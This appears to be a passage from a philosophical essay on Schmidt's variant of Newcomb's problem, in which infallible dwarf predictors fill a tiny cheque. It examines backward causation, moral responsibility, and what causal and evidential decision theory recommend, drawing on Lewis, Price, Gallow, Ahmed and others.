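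Schmidt gives the defence a weak argument, based on genes and upbringing. It would excuse every murderer in a deterministic world, so it is no surprise that the court rejects it. Nobody in Schmidt's courtroom raises the obvious defence, that the robots had already killed the dwarf when the player reached for the cheque. The court's rejection of determinism as an excuse shows that the player is responsible for taking £1,000, but it doesn't settle whether the player is also responsible for the death.

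There is also reason to doubt that responsibility requires causing the harm. In *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, Sartorio (2004) imagines two workers at a chemical plant where a leak is about to cause an explosion. They can prevent it only by pressing buttons in separate rooms at the same moment, but each decides to keep reading a magazine. Sartorio argues that each is responsible for the explosion although neither worker's failure caused it. If the other button had jammed, one worker's failure to press wouldn't have caused the explosion, and it can't matter to causation whether a person or a machine was at fault in the other room. On Sartorio's account, the workers' joint failure caused the explosion. If Sartorio is right, the court could hold the player responsible for the death without finding that the choice caused it.

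However, her view doesn't allow blame for a harm that an act merely signals, because she holds that people are responsible for an outcome only if they are responsible for something that caused it. The player might meet this condition through the greed they already had when the robots made their measurements. In that case the court would be punishing the player for the effects of yesterday's greed, which today's choice confirmed, and every cause would come before its effect.

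The court could also blame the player for being willing to kill rather than for the death. Sartorio describes a person who shoots at an enemy and misses just as a sniper's bullet kills the enemy. The shooter is responsible for trying to kill him but not for his death. A player who takes £1,000 believing that this will result in someone's death is as willing to kill as the shooter. Most people would find that willingness appalling even if they thought the belief was mistaken, so their outrage isn't good evidence that the choice caused the death.

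### Two descriptions of one death

Schmidt anticipates the reply that the player is responsible without being a cause. He answers by comparing two accounts of what happened.

On the mechanically oriented description, a configuration of particles shortly before the prediction caused the robot to predict that the player would take the £1,000 and caused the player to take it a day later. This description suits a dwarf technician who has the full details, though following them through might take a lifetime. On the anthropically oriented description, the player thought about the innocent dwarf but took the money to buy a new car. As a result, the robot predicted the choice and killed the dwarf.

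Schmidt thinks humans would come to prefer the second account. They can't obtain the details of the configuration before the choice, and without those details the configuration explains very little. If the player talked about particles, people would still ask what the player had been thinking. Schmidt expects the vast majority will eventually say that the player murdered a dwarf for £1,000, and that anyone who disagrees will seem a bit strange, because they will have no more information than everybody else. He concludes that the choice actually causes the prediction, because well-informed people who are used to such events would find this the most appropriate description.

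But one of his two accounts is about particles and has causes running forwards, while the other is about reasons and has a cause running backwards. We can easily keep the reasons and drop the backward cause by saying that the player was already greedy yesterday, the robot detected this and killed a dwarf, and today the player took the money for a car. This explains what the player was thinking and is no harder to understand than Schmidt's version.

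Schmidt has a reply for at least some players. Suppose the player was undecided yesterday and a passing thought about the car tipped the balance this morning. Then only the state of the particles yesterday was enough to settle the choice, since the player's character left it open. To explain the prediction in terms of human reasons, one would have to mention this morning's thought. The anthropically oriented description is most useful in this case, because the forward-running alternative has to be given in terms of particles. But this shows only that people would have a use for the backward explanation, and an explanation can be useful even if what it cites isn't a cause.

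Schmidt treats "cause" as more like "weed", a word whose application is settled by agreement among informed people. If gardeners all regard a plant as a weed, it is one. He is open about this, saying that he isn't concerned with "metaphysical causation" and that whether there is backward causation depends on the interests and purposes of the person judging. But a player deciding whether to give up £1,000 wants to know what giving it up would achieve. That is more like wanting to know whether a mushroom is harmless, which gardeners could all be wrong about.

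### The sealed verdict

Ćirković and Cvetićanin use the trial to argue that ordinary ways of thinking may count against Schmidt. In their version, the defence calls the dwarf engineer who programmed the predicting machine. The engineer, who believes the player is innocent, has used the machine to predict the jury's verdict. The judge warns that the prediction might illegally influence the jury, so it stays in a sealed envelope until the jurors have delivered their verdict.

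Ćirković and Cvetićanin argue that if the jury finds the player guilty and the judge then finds the word "guilty" in the envelope, this confirms the mechanically oriented description, so the jury should have acquitted. They also ask how jurors can judge the player if they are subject to the same necessity.

Schmidt considers two replies by the prosecution. The prosecutor could say that a jury is too complicated to predict. Schmidt doubts this, since a sufficiently advanced machine should be able to predict more people, and if such predictions were impossible, nobody could have linked the player to the death. The prosecutor could instead say that particles are irrelevant to justice, and call an anti-reductionist such as the physicist Roger Penrose as a witness. Schmidt thinks this would persuade more people, but that the drawback would be too great, because the court would end up trying the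 player's capacities instead of the player's acts.

The argument for acquittal is invalid. If the jury had acquitted, the envelope would have contained "not guilty", so a match shows only that the dwarfs can predict juries. A jury might also reach a predictable verdict by weighing the evidence well. The supposed consequence also seems exaggerated, since the player did act by taking the money.

The scene also breaks Schmidt's timing rules, because the engineer talks to the court in real time, and a player with such a link could learn what was on the cheque. An easy repair is to have the dwarfs write their prediction on a note too small to see, put it in an apparently empty envelope, and enlarge it after the trial.

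A problem remains for Schmidt's forecast about language. On his view, the jury's verdict causes the word in the envelope, so nobody has prejudged the case. Many people would surely feel instead that a trial is a sham if the judge already holds its result. Ćirković and Cvetićanin point out that the ordinary idea of a fair trial includes not knowing the outcome in advance. The same public might then describe the killing in terms of backward causation and the envelope in terms of forward causation. Schmidt would need a reason to trust the first description over the second.

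### Taking one box

Schmidt argues that the player should leave the £1,000 if the choice influences the prediction. He thinks two-boxers have assumed that the choice has no such influence. The philosopher C. G. Swain wrote in 1988 that players could improve their chances of becoming millionaires only by influencing a prediction already made. Schmidt replies that they can do this, and that Swain excluded backward causation from the start. Mackie agreed that backward causation would justify leaving the £1,000, but Schmidt complains that he too merely asserted that the player cannot affect the box.

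Schmidt's complaint is fair, since neither passage he quotes gives an argument. But Swain and Mackie can accept everything in his story and say that by "influence" they meant the mechanical kind, which he agrees doesn't work backward in time. Schmidt would then have to show that the anthropic kind should guide the choice, not just that people would call it causation.

The dominance argument also remains. Schlesinger's imagined adviser sees the tiny cheque and would tell the player to take the £1,000 as well. The dwarfs answer that nobody can tell the player in time. But the player already knows what the adviser would say, because the advice would be the same whichever amount was on the cheque. Weber (2016), in *A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox*, reports that Schlesinger also thought no amount of past success could make the player more confident in the predictor. Schmidt's year of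 evidence is well suited to challenge that view.

Schmidt could have given a better reply. Suppose an adviser could speak in time and the player would always follow the advice. The dwarfs would foresee this and write £0 on every cheque, so the player would always leave with £1,000. This shows that it is bad to be a player who follows such advice, but two-boxers already accept that. They say the £1,000 is still worth taking once the cheque is in the box.

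The dwarfs' own recommendation has the same limitation. They give it before they predict the choice, so it can work by ordinary forward causation, helping to make the player someone who will leave the money. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes students who defend one-boxing by arguing that committing to it makes the million likely. Many of them agreed that their reasoning also applies when both boxes are transparent, where evidential decision theory recommends taking both. The dwarfs, however, say that a player who could see the amount would "of course" take it all.

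This concession makes Schmidt's case depend on the player's ignorance. Hasan (2014) argues in *Defending Backwards* that commentators were wrong to attribute such a condition to Dummett, but in Schmidt's story what the player should do depends on it. Ignorance can certainly change which choice is reasonable, but it is harder to see how ignorance could make the choice a cause of the amount on the cheque, because the dwarfs have written that amount whether or not anyone can read it.

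The size of the cheque raises the same difficulty. Schmidt allows that two-boxing might be right if the predictor could put a human-sized cheque in the box within a minute of making the prediction, and says his case differs because the dwarfs can't do this. But the dominance argument requires only that the amount is already fixed, which it is even if the ink is made of tinions. The cheque's size keeps the story consistent by preventing the player from reading it and then cheating. A paper cheque in a box that nobody could open early would also prevent this, and the player's reasons for taking or leaving the £1,000 would be the same.

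## What causal decision theory says in Schmidt's world

Schmidt tells the player to leave the £1,000 because the choice influences the cheque. Causal decision theory judges every choice by its effects, so it is a natural way to check his advice. However, Schmidt never mentions the theory and makes no claim about what it implies in his story.

### Lewis's formula

Lewis, in *Causal decision theory* (1981), gave one of the standard versions. The agent considers a set of dependency hypotheses, each of which specifies how the things the agent cares about do and don't depend causally on what the agent does now. The value of an act A is

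U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(AK)

where P(K) is the agent's credence, or degree of belief, in the hypothesis K, and V(AK) is the value of doing A if K is true. The agent multiplies the two for each hypothesis, adds up the results and chooses the act with the highest total.

In this formula, P(K) is the same for every act. Evidential decision theory replaces it with P(K | A), the credence in K given that the agent does A, so an act scores well if it is good news about K. Lewis insists on unconditional credences because conditional ones would bring back the "news-bearing aspect" of the options (quoted in Price 2011, *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*).

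The formula doesn't require causes to come before their effects. The sum can include a hypothesis on which yesterday's cheque depends on today's choice, so the theory covers agents who believe in backward causation.

Lewis set aside agents who think they may have foreknowledge of chance events. He had no firm views about them and thought them much harder for decision theory than Newcomb's game. In an example of Price's, a correct bet on a fair coin pays $100 for heads and $50 for tails. A truthful informant with a crystal ball tells the agent that when the agent bets, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time. By the known chances, heads is the better bet, but by the informant's evidence, heads is worth $1 and tails $49.50. Lewis held elsewhere that such evidence should override the chances. But if the agent may also decline to bet, the evidence is conditional on betting, and Lewis's formula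 seems to leave it out. Price complains that causal decision theory avoids defeat here only by "withdrawing from the field".

Causal decision theory can't be set aside in Schmidt's game on the grounds that the player has foreknowledge. His world is deterministic, so it contains no chance events to foresee, and the player has no information from the future. It's less clear whether the dwarfs have any. Gallow, in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, defines foreknowledge as knowledge of future events that is caused by those events. By that definition, the dwarfs have foreknowledge on Schmidt's anthropically oriented description, where the choice causes the prediction, but not on his mechanical one. Either way, they can't pass any on to the player before the choice.

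### One chance in a thousand

Three dependency hypotheses cover the game as Schmidt describes it.

| | Leave the £1,000 | Take the £1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The cheque is for £1,000,000 either way | £1,000,000 | £1,001,000 |
| The cheque is for £0 either way | £0 | £1,000 |
| The cheque depends on the choice | £1,000,000 | £1,000 |

Let q be the player's credence that the cheque depends on the choice, and m the credence that it is for £1,000,000 whatever the player chooses. Leaving the £1,000 has an expected value of 1,000,000(q + m), and taking it has an expected value of 1,000 + 1,000,000m. The difference is 1,000,000q − 1,000, so the player should leave the £1,000 if q is greater than 1 in 1,000. The value of m doesn't matter, because it adds the same amount to both options. A player with a credence of 1% in dependence gains £9,000 in expected value by leaving the money.

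The calculation assumes that the player values money in proportion to its amount and that the choice either fully determines the cheque or has no effect on it. If leaving the £1,000 raised the probability of the million by only one percentage point, q would have to exceed 10%. The threshold would also be 10% if the million were replaced with Mackie's $10,000.

Lewis calculates V(AK) by averaging over the possibilities in which A and K are both true, weighted by the agent's credences. A player who is certain that the dwarfs never err gives no credence to leaving the £1,000 and finding £0 on the cheque, so V(AK) is undefined for that combination. The slightest doubt about the dwarfs avoids this problem, and the table assumes that the player has some doubt.

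It is harder to say what q measures. If Mackie's seer ran the game, q could be the player's credence that the seer has a hidden trapdoor, and a search of the room might show whether there is one. Schmidt's player has read the dwarfs' letter and knows how they measure, calculate and write. The remaining doubt is about which kind of dependence matters to a rational choice, so no experiment would change q.

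This makes the threshold less useful to one-boxers than it looks. If "depends causally" has a definite meaning in Lewis's formula, a player who knows the physics and that meaning should set q at either 0 or 1. A player who is unsure what kind of dependence should guide choice might still hedge, which favours leaving the £1,000 because there is so much more to gain than to lose. Claiming 99.9% confidence about anything in this debate would be bold. But Lewis's theory has no rule for hedging between views of rational choice, and a convinced two-boxer can refuse to add one.

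Quantum theory provides a real case in which causal decision theory's advice depends on which causal account one accepts. Measurements on separated, entangled particles show correlations that are hard to explain by ordinary causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that physicists and philosophers sometimes invoke backward causation to account for them. Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, argues that a causal decision theorist who gives any credence to certain causal accounts of quantum phenomena should bet against quantum mechanics in some feasible games, whatever the evidence. As in Schmidt's game, people could agree on every correlation and still bet differently. Schmidt's case differs from retrocausal accounts of entanglement because his dwarfs work without any backward influence in the physics.

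### A small miracle or a different past

To set q, the player has to evaluate the counterfactual "if the player had taken the £1,000, the dwarfs wouldn't have written the million", which Schmidt declined to discuss. Gallow argues in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that all the founders of causal decision theory accepted versions of it based on counterfactuals like this one. Lewis built his dependency hypotheses out of such counterfactuals.

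Suppose the player leaves the £1,000 at 8:00 on Tuesday and the tiny cheque is for a million. On Lewis's standard reading, if the player had taken the £1,000, the past would have been the same until just before 8:00, when a small miracle, or local breach of the laws, would have made a few neurons fire differently. The dwarfs took their measurements on Monday, so the miracle would have come too late to affect them. The cheque would still have been for £1,000,000, and the player would have left with £1,001,000. On this reading, the cheque doesn't depend on the choice, q is 0, and the player should take the £1,000.

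If we instead hold the laws fixed, then in a deterministic world a different choice on Tuesday requires a different arrangement of particles on Monday. The dwarfs would have measured that arrangement, foreseen that the player would take the £1,000, and written £0. On this reading q is 1, and the player should leave the £1,000.

Cian Dorr defended the second approach in *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (2016). On his view, if someone had acted differently, the laws would still have held and the past would have been slightly different all the way back. These differences can be microscopic, and in ordinary life nothing anyone cares about depends on them. A psychologist who predicts choices from interviews might miss them too. The player could then have chosen differently without breaking the laws, while the interview and the prediction stayed the same. In Schmidt's game, however, the dwarfs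 measure exactly these differences and set the money accordingly. The game is therefore a much better case than an ordinary Newcomb game for showing that holding the laws fixed can lead to one-boxing.

Both readings have problems. As Gallow points out, our choices naturally seem to influence neither the laws nor the initial state of the world, yet many theories of counterfactuals imply that one or the other would have been different had we chosen differently. Gallow rejects both counterfactuals when they are read causally, and adds that anyone persuaded of either would have to accept that choices influence the laws or the initial state. If Gallow is right, Schmidt can't set the counterfactual aside and still establish the influence that matters for choice.

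Gallow also distinguishes causing something from having control over it. Suppose someone else's rock is about to break a window, and you throw a rock that knocks theirs away and breaks the window. You caused the breakage and are to blame for it, but if you could only throw or not throw, you had no control over whether the window broke. Blame depends on what you caused, but causal decision theory is about what you control, so even if Schmidt's court is right that the greedy player caused the dwarf's death, it doesn't follow that the player had the control the theory requires.

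### Betting on the past

Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends evidential decision theory, uses determinism to argue against causal decision theory. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy has written a proposition on a slip of paper and offers Suzie two bets on it. Bet 1 pays her $10 if the proposition is true and costs her $1 if it is false. Bet 2 pays her $1 if it is true and costs her $10 if it is false. The proposition is that the past was such as to cause Suzie to take Bet 2.

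Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether the proposition is true or false, and Suzie can't now affect the past, so according to causal decision theory she should take Bet 1. But she is certain to lose $1 if she takes Bet 1, because the proposition is then false, and certain to win $1 if she takes Bet 2, because it is then true.

Schmidt's game has almost the same structure as Suzie's bet. The tiny cheque pays £1,000,000 if the state of Monday's particles made the player leave the £1,000, so the player is in effect betting with the dwarfs on the past. A causal decision theorist who is embarrassed by Suzie's bet but still wants to take both boxes has to explain how the two cases differ. A two-boxer who finds the million in Newcomb's original game has beaten a predictor who occasionally makes mistakes, but in Schmidt's game, if the dwarfs really are infallible, that outcome would break the laws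 of nature, just as winning Bet 1 would.

Defenders of the theory have mostly tried to repair it. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, keep a theory based on counterfactuals but separate the counterfactuals that are relevant to deliberation from those that aren't. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* deals with another of Ahmed's cases, in which someone bets on whether a deterministic system of laws is true. Suppose the agent is going to bet against the laws. On Lewis's reading, betting on them instead would have required a miracle to hold the past fixed, so the laws would have been false and a good bet would have lost.

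Such repairs could change what causal decision theory recommends in Schmidt's game. If the player may ignore every outcome that requires a miracle, then the player can ignore taking the £1,000 and also getting the million, as well as leaving the £1,000 and getting nothing. The remaining outcomes are £1,000,000 for leaving the £1,000 and £1,000 for taking it. A repair that helps Suzie in this way would therefore also make the player a one-boxer.

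In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment wants to keep the causal verdict in Newcomb's game and the evidential one in Ahmed's cases. On his account, the agent should ask how well an act turns out in possible worlds that match the actual one in every fact the decision doesn't causally affect. In Schmidt's world, if the choice doesn't affect the tiny cheque, the player should take the £1,000. But whether the choice affects the cheque is the original dispute, and it has to be settled before the player can apply Kment's test.

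### Getting to one box without backward causation

Horgan's case for one-boxing, as Craig sets it out, relies on backtracking counterfactuals. The player is almost certain that the predictor is right, whichever choice the player expects to make. Worlds in which the predictor errs are therefore irrelevant to the decision, and the closest world in which the player takes both boxes is one in which the predictor foresaw that choice.

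Isaac Levi objected that Horgan had confused two probabilities. Even if the predictor was right about most people expected to take both boxes, the predictor may have been wrong about most people who actually took both. Schmidt's story avoids this objection because the player knows that everyone who took the £1,000 got a cheque for £0 and everyone who left it got the million. Ellery Eells instead proposed counting only differences that the act would cause. On that rule, the case for one-boxing requires backward causation after all. Horgan eventually called the debate a "hopeless stalemate".

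Two-boxers have a good answer to Schmidt's main argument. A player who is going to leave the £1,000 can be certain that the dwarfs have predicted this correctly. But certainty about what will actually happen doesn't show that the dwarfs would also have been right if the player had taken the money.

Craig's predictor is God, and he argues that God's foreknowledge needs no backward causation. He also says most theists think God couldn't possibly be wrong. If so, there is no possible world in which the player takes both boxes and finds the million, and even on Lewis's reading of counterfactuals, the player should take one box. The dwarfs' infallibility is weaker because it depends on the laws of nature, so a small miracle would be enough to make them wrong. Craig's argument applies to them only if the laws are held fixed, and the two-boxer disputes that they should be.

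Craig also endorses Ferejohn's version of the payoff table, whose columns are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". Taking both boxes pays less than taking one in the first column and more in the second, so neither choice dominates. But once the dwarfs have written the cheque, the player's choice would determine whether they were right. A two-boxer can therefore object that the columns depend on the choice and can't be treated as fixed.

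Evidential decision theory has the simplest argument for taking one box. Leaving the £1,000 is a certain sign that the other box contains £1,000,000, and taking it is a certain sign that the other box contains £0, so the player compares £1,000,000 with £1,000. The player doesn't need to know why these signs are reliable.

Two-boxers reply that an act can be a sign of a good result without bringing it about. In one of Gallow's examples, two boxes each hold $100 if the predictor foresaw that the player would take the left one, and $10 if it foresaw the right one. An evidential decision theorist would pay up to $90 to take the left box. A friend who could see $100 in both would think this a waste, since the right box holds the same amount and is free. Gallow says the player mistakes control over what it is reasonable to believe about the boxes for control over what is in them. This reply won't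 persuade everyone, because people who pay $50 for the left box end up with $50, while people who take the right one end up with $10.

### Does Price leave anything to disagree about?

Price wants to end the dispute by changing our view of causation. He proposes that an outcome causally depends on an act if an expert, judging from the agent's point of view, would treat the act as changing the outcome's probability. On this view, a choice causes the million if it remains good evidence for the million even to the person making it. Newcomb's game then involves backward causation, and taking one box is the right choice under both causal and evidential decision theory.

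The obvious worry is that this makes every correlation a cause. Suppose a gene leads to both smoking and cancer. In Cavalcanti's version of this example, 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have the gene. If cancer has a value of −100 and the pleasure of smoking has a value of 1, a simple evidential calculation gives −19 for smoking and −2 for abstaining. But abstaining can't remove the gene, and Price agrees that it would be idiotic to say it could.

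He answers that the smoker is mistaken about probability. If the gene works by creating a desire to smoke, the smoker can notice the desire before choosing. Once the smoker knows of it, the choice provides no further evidence about the gene. Lewis accepted that this defence works for fully rational agents who know their own minds, but he wanted a decision theory for less self-aware people too.

The defence doesn't apply to the dwarfs, because they predict from the exact arrangement of particles, which the player can't discover by introspection. An undecided player who knows all their desires may still learn something about the cheque by choosing. So Price can tell the smoker to smoke and Schmidt's player to leave the £1,000, using the language of either theory.

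That leaves little difference between the two theories in Schmidt's game. Price allows people to keep an older concept of causation, on which a choice can be evidence for an outcome without causing it. They could then say that the choice doesn't cause the million, but he thinks they should still leave the £1,000. For him, the remaining disagreement is about how to use the word "cause".

Two-boxers will say that Schmidt has only moved the disagreement. Gallow discusses a case in which Santa has left one child a toy and the other a lump of coal. An oracle who sees the future tells you that the toy is in whichever gift you will put a decorative sticker on. The philosopher Roberts holds that you can rationally put the sticker on your own gift as a means of getting the toy, and concludes that doing so causes Santa's earlier choice. This closely resembles Schmidt's argument that the choice is a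 means of getting the million. Gallow assumes that the sticker has no such effect, and many readers will find it easier to doubt that the sticker is a means of getting the toy than to believe that it influences Santa.

Price knows that new labels can't turn an irrational act into a rational one. He mainly disputes the claim that someone who took one box would have been $1,000 richer for taking both, which he thinks evidential decision theorists have granted too quickly. If he is right, the case for two boxes loses its main support. But a two-boxer can accept Price's use of the word "cause" and still ask how much the dwarfs' cheque would have been for if the player had taken the £1,000.
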